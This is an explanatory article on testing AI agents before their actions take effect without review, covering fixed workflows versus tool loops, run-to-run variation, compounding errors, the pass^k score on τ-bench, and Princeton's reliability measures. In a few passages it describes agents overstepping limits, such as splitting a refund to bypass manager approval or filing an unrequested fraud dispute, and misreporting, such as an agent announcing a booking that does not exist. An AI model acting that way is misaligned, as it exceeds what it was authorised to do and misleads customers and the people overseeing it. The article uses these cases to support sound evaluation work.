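# Evaluating AI agents before delegating decisions to them: consistency, predictability and the difference from fixed workflows

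## Agents, simple tool loops and fixed workflows

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, decides at run time which steps to take towards a goal. Besides writing text, the model can call tools, which are functions the surrounding software provides, such as a web search, a database query, a payment system or a command line. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and do research. In many of these jobs, a person still reviews what the agent proposes before it takes effect. Companies are tempted to drop this review because it is often the slow and expensive part of the process.

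Delegating a decision to an agent means letting its action take effect without a person approving it first. Whoever delegates the decision needs to know how the agent will behave on new cases. This is difficult because an agent can do the same job differently each time and can take actions that nobody listed in advance. Repeatable behaviour helps, because a test is of little use if the system behaves differently the next day. But it is not enough, since an agent can also make the same mistake every time.

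A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, and a trajectory is the ordered record of the actions the agent took in that run. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide Anthropic published in January 2026, uses "trial" and "transcript" for roughly the same things. It distinguishes both from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. The success rate is the share of runs that end in the required result, so 18 successful runs out of 20 give a rate of 90%. An agent can announce a successful booking when the airline's database holds no reservation, and a test that checks only the announcement will count that run as a success.

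The harness, or scaffold, is the program around the model. It supplies the tools and instructions, carries out the calls the model requests, returns the results and enforces limits. Anthropic notes that testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together. Changing the model or adding a tool therefore creates a new agent, which the earlier score did not measure.

### Who chooses the next step

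In a note of 20 December 2024, the software developer Simon Willison complained that most people who use the word "agent" assume everyone else shares their definition. His note recommended Anthropic's post *Building effective agents*, whose title it shared. In that post, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang distinguished workflows from agents in a way that later writers often repeat. In a workflow, program code sets the path in advance and calls a language model at certain points, whereas in an agent the model directs the process and chooses its own tools as it goes. Schluntz and Zhang recommended workflows for well-defined tasks, where predictability matters, and agents for open-ended problems where the number of steps can't be predicted.

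"Fixed workflow" is the clearer name, though such a workflow can still branch or loop. In a branching workflow, one model call might classify an incoming message as a refund request or a technical question, and code then sends each kind down its own path. In a looping workflow, one model call might draft a text and another criticise it until the draft passes. The model's output affects what happens next, but only by selecting among branches that a programmer wrote. *Workflow vs. Agent*, a post by the machine-learning platform Hugging Face, distinguishes the two by who controls the next action at run time, which is a better test than looking for loops.

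The simplest common agent is the ReAct loop, which Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, named after "reasoning" and "acting". It works like this:

1. The harness gives the model the task, a description of the tools and a record of everything that has happened so far, which together form the context.
2. The model writes a thought, a piece of reasoning in ordinary language. A thought changes nothing outside the context.
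3. The model writes an action, consisting of the name of a tool and the inputs for it.
4. The harness executes the action and adds the result, called an observation, to the context.
5. The cycle starts again with the longer context, until the model chooses to finish or the harness reaches a limit on steps.

The context at step $t$ is $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, where the $o$'s are observations and the $a$'s are actions, and the model draws its next action from a distribution $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. Each action therefore depends on all the earlier ones, and a mistake at step 2 is still in the context at step 9. Yao and colleagues extended this setup by letting some of the actions be thoughts.

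In one experiment, the model answered questions that required reading two or more Wikipedia articles. It could use three tools, which opened an article, found a phrase in it and submitted an answer. The loop stopped after seven steps because more steps did not improve the results. The researchers then read a sample of the runs with wrong answers. In 47% of them the reasoning had gone wrong, which included runs where the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. In another 23% a search had returned nothing useful. The model was Google's PaLM, which has long since been overtaken, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest. But unlike a fixed workflow, a tool loop always leaves the model to decide what to look up next and when to stop.

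*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool loop had become the standard way to build an agent by 2026, and argues that this is a mistake. Its example is a program that must fetch eight web pages, summarise each and write a report. Three lines of ordinary code will visit all eight pages every time. A model in charge of the same loop may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or write the report too early, because it samples each decision about what to do next from a probability distribution. A better model makes these mistakes less often, but it can still make them.

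This seems right for tasks whose structure is known beforehand, and Qi and colleagues accept that exploratory work may need the model in charge. The argument doesn't establish how often a good model skips the fifth page. That has to be measured, because few people would worry about a slip that happens once in a million runs.

### One refund request, three designs

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that her coffee machine arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The shop refunds damaged goods within 30 days, and a refund above $100 needs a manager's approval. She has bought two machines there, one for $80 in the spring and one for $150 last week. The cracked one is the $150 machine, so the case should go to a manager.

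A fixed workflow might handle the request in four steps. A model call extracts the product and the complaint from her message. Code fetches her most recent order for that product. Code then compares its date and price with the policy and picks one of three branches: refund, refuse or refer to a manager. Finally, another model call drafts a reply, and a clerk checks it and makes any payment.

A tester can list every branch and run cases through each, including orders 30 and 31 days old. The tester must also check the two model calls, because a fixed workflow determines the path but not the output of each call. The first call may mistake the coffee machine for a coffee grinder, and the last may generate a promise of money after the code has rejected the request. The workflow always runs the policy check, but its path can still contain mistakes. If a customer complains about the older of two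 machines, this workflow fetches the wrong order every time, though the tester can find that mistake by reading the code.

A ReAct loop with read-only tools can do the same job. It can search the customer's orders, open one and read the policy, and it ends with a recommendation to the clerk. In one run it finds both orders, opens both, reads the policy and recommends referring the case to a manager. In another it opens only the spring order, sees that the 30 days are over and recommends a refusal. The tester now has to check tool choice, including whether the agent opened the right records with the right inputs, and whether it stopped at the right point. An agent can stop before it has read the policy, or repeat one search until the harness cuts it off.

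Listing every path is no longer practical, so the tester has to sample runs. Ten calls, each to one of three tools, allow 59,049 sequences of tool names, before counting the inputs to each call. The possible damage is still small. The agent can give the clerk bad advice or open a record it had no reason to see.

In the third design the agent can issue refunds and store credit, send emails, keep notes from one conversation to the next and revise its plan when something fails. No clerk stands between it and the payment system. All the earlier checks remain, and the tester has several more to make:

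- Side effects: the tester has to look at the payment ledger and the outgoing mail as well as the reply. If the refund tool pays and then times out, and the agent tries again, the customer has her money twice and the final message looks fine.
- Changed state: the first run leaves the order refunded and a note in the agent's memory. A second run is a different test unless the tester restores both.
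- Recovery: how often the agent notices a wrong step, and whether it can still repair it. It can reverse a store credit, but not an email.
- Spread of cost: one run may take four model calls and the next one forty. The average hides the expensive runs, so the tester needs the whole distribution.
- Scope: whether the agent stayed within what the shop authorised it to do, which needs a score separate from success.
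- Handing over: whether the agent passes the case to a person when it should, without passing on everything else too.

An agent can easily complete a task while exceeding its scope. If it pays the $150 as two refunds of $75, it satisfies the customer but bypasses the manager. Anthropic gives a sample test for a refund agent that requires an identity check, a refund of at most $100, a confirmation message and a closed ticket, all within ten turns. As written, the test lists required calls but does not forbid others, so the split refund would probably pass.

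The opposite error also happens. According to the same guide, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy during a simulated airline task, and the test marked the run as a failure. Anthropic thought the result was better for the customer, but an airline might also consider it a failure.

The second and third designs differ in degree. Many agents with wide powers are ReAct loops with more tools and more authority, and a shop could choose something in between, such as a loop with a refund tool limited to $20. Mixed designs are also common. Hugging Face describes one in which a script pays the simple refunds and an agent handles the remaining conversations. A tester should therefore judge a system by what it can read, change and decide for itself, whatever its maker calls it.

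### Why identical requests give different runs

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then usually draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how often less probable tokens are drawn.

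In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) analyze a toy refund agent that chooses among four next moves, each treated as a single token. At a temperature of 1, the agent has a 64% chance of looking up the order, a 20% chance of passing the case on, a 14% chance of asking a question and a 2% chance of denying the request. Two identical requests would therefore begin with different moves slightly more than half the time. The chance of a lookup rises to 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 45% at a temperature of 2.

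A different token often changes only the wording of a chatbot's reply, but it can make an agent call a different tool, which returns a different observation. The two runs then have different contexts and may never converge.

As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of picking the most likely token approaches one, and at exactly zero, software always picks it. Even then, the output is often not repeatable because of the serving hardware and software. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of a sum. A server processes requests from many users together in batches, and the batch size affects that order. When two tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digits can change which one is picked.

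Horace He measured the effect in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). He sent the same request 1,000 times to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero, asking it to tell him about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 distinct responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

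All 1,000 answers matched when the test used modified routines that keep the order of additions the same for any batch size. The modified routines were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, they took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. A year later, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still describes temperature-zero output that changes with the batch, and warns that many evaluations rest on the false assumption that it does not.

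An agent can behave differently from run to run even if its model is perfectly repeatable, because its environment can change. Hydari and Iqbal point to databases that change between runs, web pages that someone edits and tools that time out. Testers can freeze or replay these to find the cause of a particular failure, but they need repeated runs under realistic conditions to estimate how the agent will perform in service. When every customer must get the right result, the average success rate is too lenient a measure, so testers also report pass^k, the probability that all $k$ runs succeed.

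### How small errors add up

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, and the task fails as soon as one step fails, a task of $t$ steps succeeds with probability $p^t$. With 99% per step, a task of four steps succeeds about 96% of the time and a task of 70 steps about 49% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to give the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen level $s$:

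$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For an overall success rate of 50%, this gives a task length of 69 steps if each step succeeds 99% of the time, and 693 steps if each succeeds 99.9% of the time. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step makes the feasible task ten times as long, though a test of single steps would hardly show it.

The arithmetic assumes that each step has the same chance of success, whatever happened before, and that the agent never recovers from an error. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption by giving models a list of words with a number attached to each, then naming one word per turn and asking for the running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, but accuracy on single turns still fell as the turns went on. The more wrong totals the researchers planted in the earlier conversation, the lower the accuracy at turn 100. So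 one mistake can make the next more likely, and in that case $p^t$ is too optimistic. Earlier errors did not have this effect on models that reason at length before answering.

An agent's success rate is a poor guide to how well it recovers from errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, cites a comparison of three models in which GPT-3.5 got 66% of its answers right and corrected 26.8% of its own errors. The strongest of the three got 94% right but corrected only 16.7% of its errors. These are old models, and the few errors a strong model makes may be the hard ones. Still, testers have to measure recovery separately.

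Whether real agents follow the formula is in dispute. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human explained the results on one set of tasks fairly well. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would then have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. In 2026 he concluded instead that the risk declines as a task goes on.

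*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that results from many different tasks cannot show that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works through a task. Suppose half the tasks have a 1% risk of failure at each step and half have a 10% risk. The average risk at the first step is 5.5%. After 20 steps, most runs of the harder tasks have failed, so the average risk among the remaining runs is about 2%, even though the risk within each task never changed. Repeated runs of the same task can show whether the risk falls within a task or only the mix of tasks changes.

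The compounding formula works reasonably well for a rough forecast. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three shapes of decline across 10,664 trajectories. The geometric one, in which each further step multiplies success by the same factor, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The other eight showed a cliff, where strong models stayed almost perfect up to a certain length and then failed. Testing only short tasks would have given no warning of this failure.

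## Succeeding every time: τ-bench and the pass^k score

The pass^k score comes from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that Sierra, a company that builds such agents, released in June 2024. The Greek letter tau stands for "tool-agent-user". The original benchmark has two settings, an online shop and an airline. A task runs like this:

1. The harness loads a database of customers and their orders or bookings. It gives the agent a written policy and a set of tools that read or change the database.
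2. A second language model plays the customer. It has a specific request, such as changing a flight or getting a refund, and the agent learns about the request only through the conversation.
3. The agent and the customer exchange messages, and the agent calls tools along the way.
4. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. If they differ, the run fails.

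An agent therefore fails if it does everything the customer asked but also changes something else, which happens quite often. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* reports that in tests on a later version of the benchmark, many models ordered the replacement card the customer wanted and then filed a fraud dispute nobody had requested.

The agent can take any steps that leave the database in the correct final state. The simulated customer is also a language model, so its wording changes from run to run, and the agent has to handle that variation as well as its own randomness.

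### Two scores that move in opposite directions

Suppose an agent solves a certain task with probability $p$, and runs are independent. Two scores describe what happens over $k$ runs:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ succeed. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. The two scores are the same for one run, but as $k$ grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

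A 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues on models that write code made pass@k popular. The score suits that job because a programmer can run ten attempts through automatic tests, keep one that works and delete the others. It is the wrong score for an agent that pays refunds, because the customer gets one run and a failed attempt may already have moved her money.

The gap between the scores can be wide. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. It solved about 42% of the tasks in some runs but not others, so a single demonstration of these could have shown either success or failure.

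An average success rate doesn't show this difference. Suppose agent A always solves six of ten tasks and never solves the other four, while agent B solves each task 60% of the time. Both average 60%. Over eight runs, agent A has a pass^8 of 0.60 because it solves the same six tasks every time. Agent B has a pass^8 of $0.6^8$, or about 0.017. Their pass@8 scores are 0.60 and about 0.999, so agent B looks far better on pass@8 but far worse on pass^8.

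Pass^8 measures the chance that an agent gets the same request right all eight times, which is different from the chance of serving eight different customers in a row. If eight customers each bring one of the ten tasks at random, both agents have a 1.7% chance of getting all eight right. Agent A is still easier to deploy, because a tester can find the four tasks it fails and send them to a clerk. Agent B has no such set of tasks to hand over. But despite its high score for repeatability, agent A always fails customers who bring one of those four tasks.

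In the original 2024 results, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks in a single run, and its pass^8 was about 25%. That drop shocked people at the time, but it would have been larger if every task had been equally hard for GPT-4o. Its pass^8 would then have been $0.61^8$, or about 2%. The model must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

The same reasoning sets limits on any agent's pass^k. If all tasks are equally hard for the agent, pass^k is at its lowest and equals the average success rate raised to the power $k$. If the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others, pass^k is at its highest and equals the average success rate. An agent with an 80% average can therefore have a pass^4 anywhere between 41% and 80%, and finding the actual value requires running each task repeatedly.

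### Estimating pass^k from a few runs

Nobody knows $p$ for a real task. A tester runs the task $n$ times, counts $c$ successes and estimates the scores from those two numbers:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The symbol $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick $k$ things out of $n$. The second formula gives the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded.

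Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs and the tester wants pass^4. There are 70 ways to pick four runs from the eight and 15 ways to pick four from the six successes, so the estimate is 15/70, or 0.21. Schmid's *Pass@k vs Pass^k* instead gives the formula as the success rate raised to the fourth power. That shortcut produces $(6/8)^4$, or 0.32, which is about 50% higher.

If the agent's true success rate were exactly 75%, then 0.32 would be the right answer. But 6 out of 8 is only an estimate of the true rate, and its errors don't average out when the estimate is raised to a power. For example, suppose an agent with a true success rate of 50%, and so a true pass^2 of 0.25, is run twice. Both runs fail a quarter of the time, one succeeds half the time, and both succeed a quarter of the time. The shortcut gives 0, 0.25 and 1 in these cases, which averages 0.375. Counting pairs of runs gives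 0, 0 and 1, which averages 0.25, the true value.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that the shortcut in effect picks runs with replacement. It can therefore count one lucky run several times, but picking a run twice gives no evidence that a fresh run would succeed. The bias is upwards for any task the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails. With a true success rate of 75%, eight runs and $k=4$, the shortcut averages 0.39, but the correct value is 0.32.

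Raising the overall success rate to the power k is a similar mistake at the level of the whole benchmark, and it would give agents A and B the same score of 0.017. The tester has to work out pass^k for each task first and then average the results.

Even the correct formula can overstate reliability when an agent succeeds in every run. Eight successes in eight runs give a pass^k estimate of 1, but an agent with a true success rate of 69% would get that result about one time in twenty.

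### Results on the newer versions

Sierra has released two successors to τ-bench. τ²-bench, from June 2025, added a telecom setting in which the customer also has tools, so the agent may have to talk the customer through fixing a phone. τ³-bench, from March 2026, added a banking setting, a voice version and corrections to the older tasks.

Single-run scores on the older settings are now high. Sierra reports that the best models routinely score above 80% on airline, retail and telecom. *Tau2 Telecom*, LLM Stats' collection of published scores, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3%. By the limits above, a model with that average must have a pass^4 of at least 97%, so pass^4 will barely distinguish the leading models any more. Such a model could still be unreliable at higher volumes, because its pass^100 could be anywhere from 50% to 99%.

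Results for repeated runs are scarcer. In *SEATauBench*, Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5-Mini and two open models three times on each of the corrected airline and retail tasks in τ²-bench. In English, the models averaged 62% on a single run. The ratio of pass^3 to the single-run score averaged 0.66, which implies a pass^3 of about 41%. These were not the strongest models available, so the results are weak evidence of how the current leaders would perform.

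An agent can have a high ratio and still solve few tasks. One that always solves the same task in a hundred and never solves the others has a perfect ratio of 1. When Nguyen and colleagues translated the whole test into five other languages, Qwen3-235B had the highest ratio, although it was the least successful of the three models in English and did badly on the translated retail tasks. It solved fewer tasks but was more consistent on the ones it could solve.

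The banking tasks in τ³-bench are much harder. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes 97 tasks built around 698 internal documents. An average task draws on about 19 of the documents and needs between nine and ten tool calls. Many of the tools are missing from the agent's initial list, so it has to find them in the documentation. The agent also has to follow the bank's rules, which may require it to cancel a card that a customer who has lost a wallet asks to freeze.

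At launch, GPT-5.2 had the best single-run score, 25.5%, and no system had a pass^4 above 13.4%. Sierra gives GPT-5.2's pass^4 as 9.3%, so a different system apparently did best over four runs. Giving the agents the relevant documents raised the best single-run score only to about 40%. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in applying the rules after finding them.

A few months later GPT-5.5 reached 37.4% on a single run and 20.6% on pass^4. Part of the gain may come from the harness, because Sierra now let each model choose among several ways of searching the documents. On Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark*, newer models score slightly above 50%, led by Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, but the benchmark doesn't report pass^k. A model that averages 51.3% could have a pass^4 as low as 7%.

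### Errors in the test

Flaws in the tests cause some of the failures on these benchmarks. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, a page of Princeton University's leaderboard for agents, reports that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems, including wrong answer keys, contradictions in the policy and ambiguous descriptions. The highest accuracy on all 50 tasks was 58.8%. Princeton HAL's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a highest accuracy of 83.1% on the remaining 26.

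This is a very large share of bad tasks for a benchmark that so many developers have quoted. Some of the bad tasks can still be passed, since agents have scored above 52%. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that follows the policy fails every run, while an agent that breaks the policy in the expected way passes. If the task is ambiguous, the result can depend on which reasonable reading the agent picks in that run, and the tester then blames the agent for being inconsistent.

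Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measured the effect of ambiguity in their desktop tests by rewriting the instructions to state what counted as success. GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 45% to 58%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 61% to 67%. The researchers based the clarifications on the scoring scripts, so the agents learned more than a user would normally tell them. Real customers are vague too, and an agent that asks what they mean is more useful than one that guesses. Still, a tester should rule out ambiguous instructions as the cause of failures before concluding that an agent is unreliable.

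Random sampling explained only part of the inconsistency. The same researchers set the temperature to zero and used modified routines like those in the Thinking Machines experiment. Pass^3 rose for two models and fell for a third. For OpenCUA, one of the two that improved, it rose from 12.5% to 18%, still below the single-run score of 25.9%. The two scores would have been equal if nothing had varied between runs. The remaining variation presumably came from the desktop environment.

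The corrections in τ³-bench, which draw on an audit by Amazon and fixes from other users, including Anthropic, seem to have helped. Nguyen and colleagues ran three models three times each on 50 corrected airline tasks. For 46 of the tasks, at least one model succeeded at least once, and the other four may just be hard.

Good tasks can also produce a misleading score if the agent has seen them before. In December 2025, Princeton HAL removed one agent's results from *TAU-bench Airline* because the worked examples in the agent's instructions included tasks from the test.

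### How many tasks and runs a ranking needs

Many published scores are based on a single run of each task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticises this practice and reports an experiment with ten runs of each of 500 tasks. Running each task more times helps, but only up to a point.

Milletarì and Kundu separate two sources of error. With $M$ tasks and $N$ runs of each, the variance of the measured success rate is

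$$\frac{v}{M} + \frac{q}{MN}$$

Here $v$ is the variance of the true success rates across tasks, and $q$ is the average of $p(1-p)$, which measures how much results vary between runs of the same task. The square root of the total is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured score and the true one. Extra runs of each task shrink only the second term, because the first comes from the choice of tasks, and a different set would have been easier or harder.

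They illustrate this with a simulated benchmark of 20 tasks, each run 20 times, with true success rates anywhere between 0 and 1. The standard error is 0.073, so a 95% interval extends about 14 percentage points either way. If a tester wrongly treats the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks, the standard error appears to be 0.025, about a third of its true size. Even with unlimited runs on those 20 tasks, the true standard error would still be 0.07.

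A tester with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between more tasks and more runs per task. The table applies the formulas from Milletarì and Kundu to 400 total runs, assuming the true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error of success rate | Standard error of pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 0.025 | no estimate possible |
| 100 | 4 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
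| 50 | 8 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.068 | 0.064 |

To estimate the average success rate, it is best to run as many tasks as possible once each. Pass^4 needs at least four runs per task, and any further runs are more useful on new tasks. Under the same assumptions, a five-point gap in pass^4 between two agents is statistically significant only with about 500 tasks run four times each, or about 320 run eight times each. The original airline set has 50 tasks and the banking set has 97.

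By this standard, the 11-point gap in pass^4 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 is probably real, since its standard error is at most about 5 points. The order of the top three models in the Artificial Analysis ranking means very little, because they are within 0.8 points of one another and each of the 97 tasks is worth about one point.

Running each task more than the minimum of $k$ times also helps identify which tasks are safe to delegate. With exactly four runs, the pass^4 estimate for a single task can only be 0 or 1, which is useless for this purpose. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends between $2k$ and $4k$ runs for pass@k. The advice also applies to pass^k because the two estimators have the same worst-case error, and for pass^4 it would mean 8 to 16 runs. The paper's worst-case margin is one to two points with 974 problems, but the same formula gives six to nine points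 with 50 tasks. These margins include only the error from the runs, not from the choice of tasks.

Comparing two agents task by task is more sensitive than comparing their averages, because both face the same easy and hard tasks. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count the tasks that go from unreliable to solved every time and subtract those that go the other way. The clarified instructions gave GPT-5 a net gain of 48 tasks.

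Comparing agents task by task also shows where performance fell even though the average rose. Milletarì and Kundu tested a model on 104 banking-support tasks from Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business work, before and after extra training. The average success rate rose from 48% to 62%, but the rate fell on 28 of the tasks. Some of those drops will be noise, even with 20 runs per task, but it is worth checking them before replacing a working agent with one that has a higher average.

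Resampling whole tasks is a simple way to get accurate confidence intervals. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), the paper that introduced Thinkingbox, repeatedly draws tasks at random from the benchmark, keeps all 20 results for each task together, and records how much the average varies.

All of this assumes that the benchmark's tasks are a random sample of the work the agent will do. A benchmark of deliberately chosen tricky cases is not such a sample, and more runs won't make it representative. But if a shop has a complete list of the requests its agent will handle, the choice of tasks adds no error, and more runs can make the estimate as precise as the shop likes.

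### Path, severity and warning

Pass^k counts each run only as a success or a failure, and success on τ-bench depends mainly on the final state of the database. An agent that opens forty customers' records to find one booking gets the same mark as an agent that goes straight to the right record. An agent that cancels an order by mistake and then restores it exactly also leaves no trace in the final database. Agents with similar scores can also do very different amounts of work. In the banking tests, Shi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 with a command line did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 but took roughly nine times as long and ran 2.3 times as many commands.

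Pass^k counts all failures the same. An agent that refuses a valid refund fails the task, and so does one that pays the refund to a stranger. The shop can fix the refusal with an apology and a payment, but it may never recover the money it sent to the wrong person. An agent with a pass^8 of 70% and harmless failures may therefore be a better choice for delegation than one with 90% whose rare failures are expensive. Milletarì and Kundu acknowledge that their statistics cannot replace tests of robustness or of how severe failures are.

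The score also doesn't measure whether an agent warns of likely failures. Suppose two agents each fail one run in five, but the first reports low confidence before most of its failures. A clerk can take over those cases and leave the rest to the agent. The second agent reports the same confidence every time, so the clerk has to check everything, even though the two agents' pass^k scores could be identical. A tester has to measure confidence separately, along with the path and the damage. High success rates can't replace these measurements, since Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

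## Twelve measures of reliability: the Princeton study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University study, defines twelve measures covering consistency, robustness, confidence and damage. It applies them to the same set of agents, built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Over about two years of new models, accuracy, the study's term for the success rate, improved greatly, but reliability improved only slightly. This difference is hard to interpret because several of the measures rise with accuracy for purely arithmetical reasons and others have little room to rise.

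### The engineering definition

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure, for a specified period and under specified conditions. A pump, for example, might have a 99% chance of running for 10,000 hours at a given pressure. To calculate this, an engineer needs a clear definition of failure, limits on the operating conditions, and an operational profile, which describes the demands the system will face.

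Rabanser and colleagues argue that AI agents don't yet have any of these. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. It may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that its designers never listed, so there is no fixed set of demands. The software, data and users around it also keep changing. The researchers therefore use measures of behaviour that testers can compute now, instead of estimating the probability of failure-free operation. They point out that software engineers also began by counting defects, before they had formal models of reliability.

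This argument is most convincing for an agent that browses the open web. By contrast, a shop whose agent handles only refunds can take its operational profile from last year's requests, define a failure as a wrong payment and keep the software fixed during the test. It could then estimate a failure rate in the classical sense, though it would need a new estimate whenever its products or customers changed.

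### The twelve measures

Rabanser and colleagues took their four dimensions from safety standards in fields such as aviation, nuclear power, railways and car manufacturing. Engineers in these fields want a system to behave the same way under the same conditions, keep working when conditions change, fail in foreseeable ways, and do little damage when it fails. Aviation regulators, for instance, aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours but accept minor faults far more often.

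All twelve scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Measure | What the tester compares |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure across runs of one task |
| | Action mix | How often each type of action occurs in different runs |
| | Action order | The sequence of actions in different runs |
| | Resources | Cost, time and number of calls in different runs |
| Robustness | Fault | Accuracy with failing tools and normal accuracy |
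| | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats and normal accuracy |
| | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded requests and normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Confidence in successes and confidence in failures |
| | Brier score | Confidence and result, run by run |
| Safety | Compliance | Tasks with and without a broken rule |
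| | Harm severity | How serious the broken rules were |

#### Consistency

If the agent succeeds in a share $s$ of its runs of a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

$$1 - 4s(1-s) = (2s-1)^2$$

and the benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. A task with five successes in five runs scores 1, and so does a task with none. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. The score rewards agreement between runs, whether the agent is right or wrong.

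With only five runs, the score overstates consistency on average. If an agent's success on a task is a coin flip, its true consistency is 0, but its runs sometimes agree by chance, so its score averages 0.2. In general, an agent with true consistency $C$ gets an average score of $C + (1-C)/K$ from $K$ runs. A reported 0.60 from five runs therefore suggests a true value of about 0.50.

The first version of the study used a faulty formula. Princeton HAL explains that the formula gave a score of 0 to every task whose runs did not all agree, so the result was the share of tasks with unanimous runs. A task with four successes in five runs therefore scored the same as one with three. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which predates the correction, lists an outcome consistency of 0.538 for the model, meaning that its runs were unanimous on 14 of the 26 tasks.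 Scores from before and after the correction are not comparable. The older ones include the range of 30% to 75% that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave in *New Paper*, their blog post announcing the study.

Two measures compare trajectories. For each pair of runs $i$ and $j$ of the same task, the tester computes

$$\text{mix}_{ij} = 1 - \text{JSD}(p_i, p_j) \qquad\qquad \text{order}_{ij} = 1 - \frac{d(a_i, a_j)}{\max(|a_i|, |a_j|)}$$

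and then averages over all pairs and tasks. Here $p_i$ gives the share of each type of action in run $i$, and $a_i$ is the sequence of actions. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two runs have the same mix of actions and 1 if they have no type of action in common. With $m = (p+q)/2$, it is

$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{m(x)} + \tfrac12\sum_x q(x)\log_2\frac{q(x)}{m(x)}$$

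The distance $d$ is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other. Suppose one run of the refund agent searches the orders, opens one, reads the policy and pays. Another run reads the policy first, then searches the orders, opens one and pays. Both use the same four actions, so the score for action mix is 1. Moving the policy step takes one deletion and one insertion, so the score for action order is $1 - 2/4$, or 0.5. The mix score ignores the inputs to each action, so a refund of $50 and a refund of $150 count as the same action.

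Resource consistency is $e^{-v}$, where $v$ is the average ratio of the standard deviation to the mean for cost, time and calls. If the standard deviations average 20% of the means, the score is 0.82. The overall consistency score weights outcomes, trajectories and resources equally.

#### Robustness

Each robustness score is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9, and so does one that drops from 20% to 18%. The ratio can also hide large changes in which questions an agent solves. If an agent normally solves 50 questions and solves a different 50 after someone rewords the whole set, it still scores 1.

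#### Predictability

At the end of each run, the harness shows the agent a record of what it did and asks for its confidence in the result, from 0 to 100. Let $c_i$ be that confidence as a fraction and $y_i$ be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. For $N$ results, the measures are

$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1 - \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|\bar y_b - \bar c_b|$$

$$P_{\text{disc}} = \frac{\text{success–failure pairs where the success has higher confidence}}{\text{all success–failure pairs}}$$

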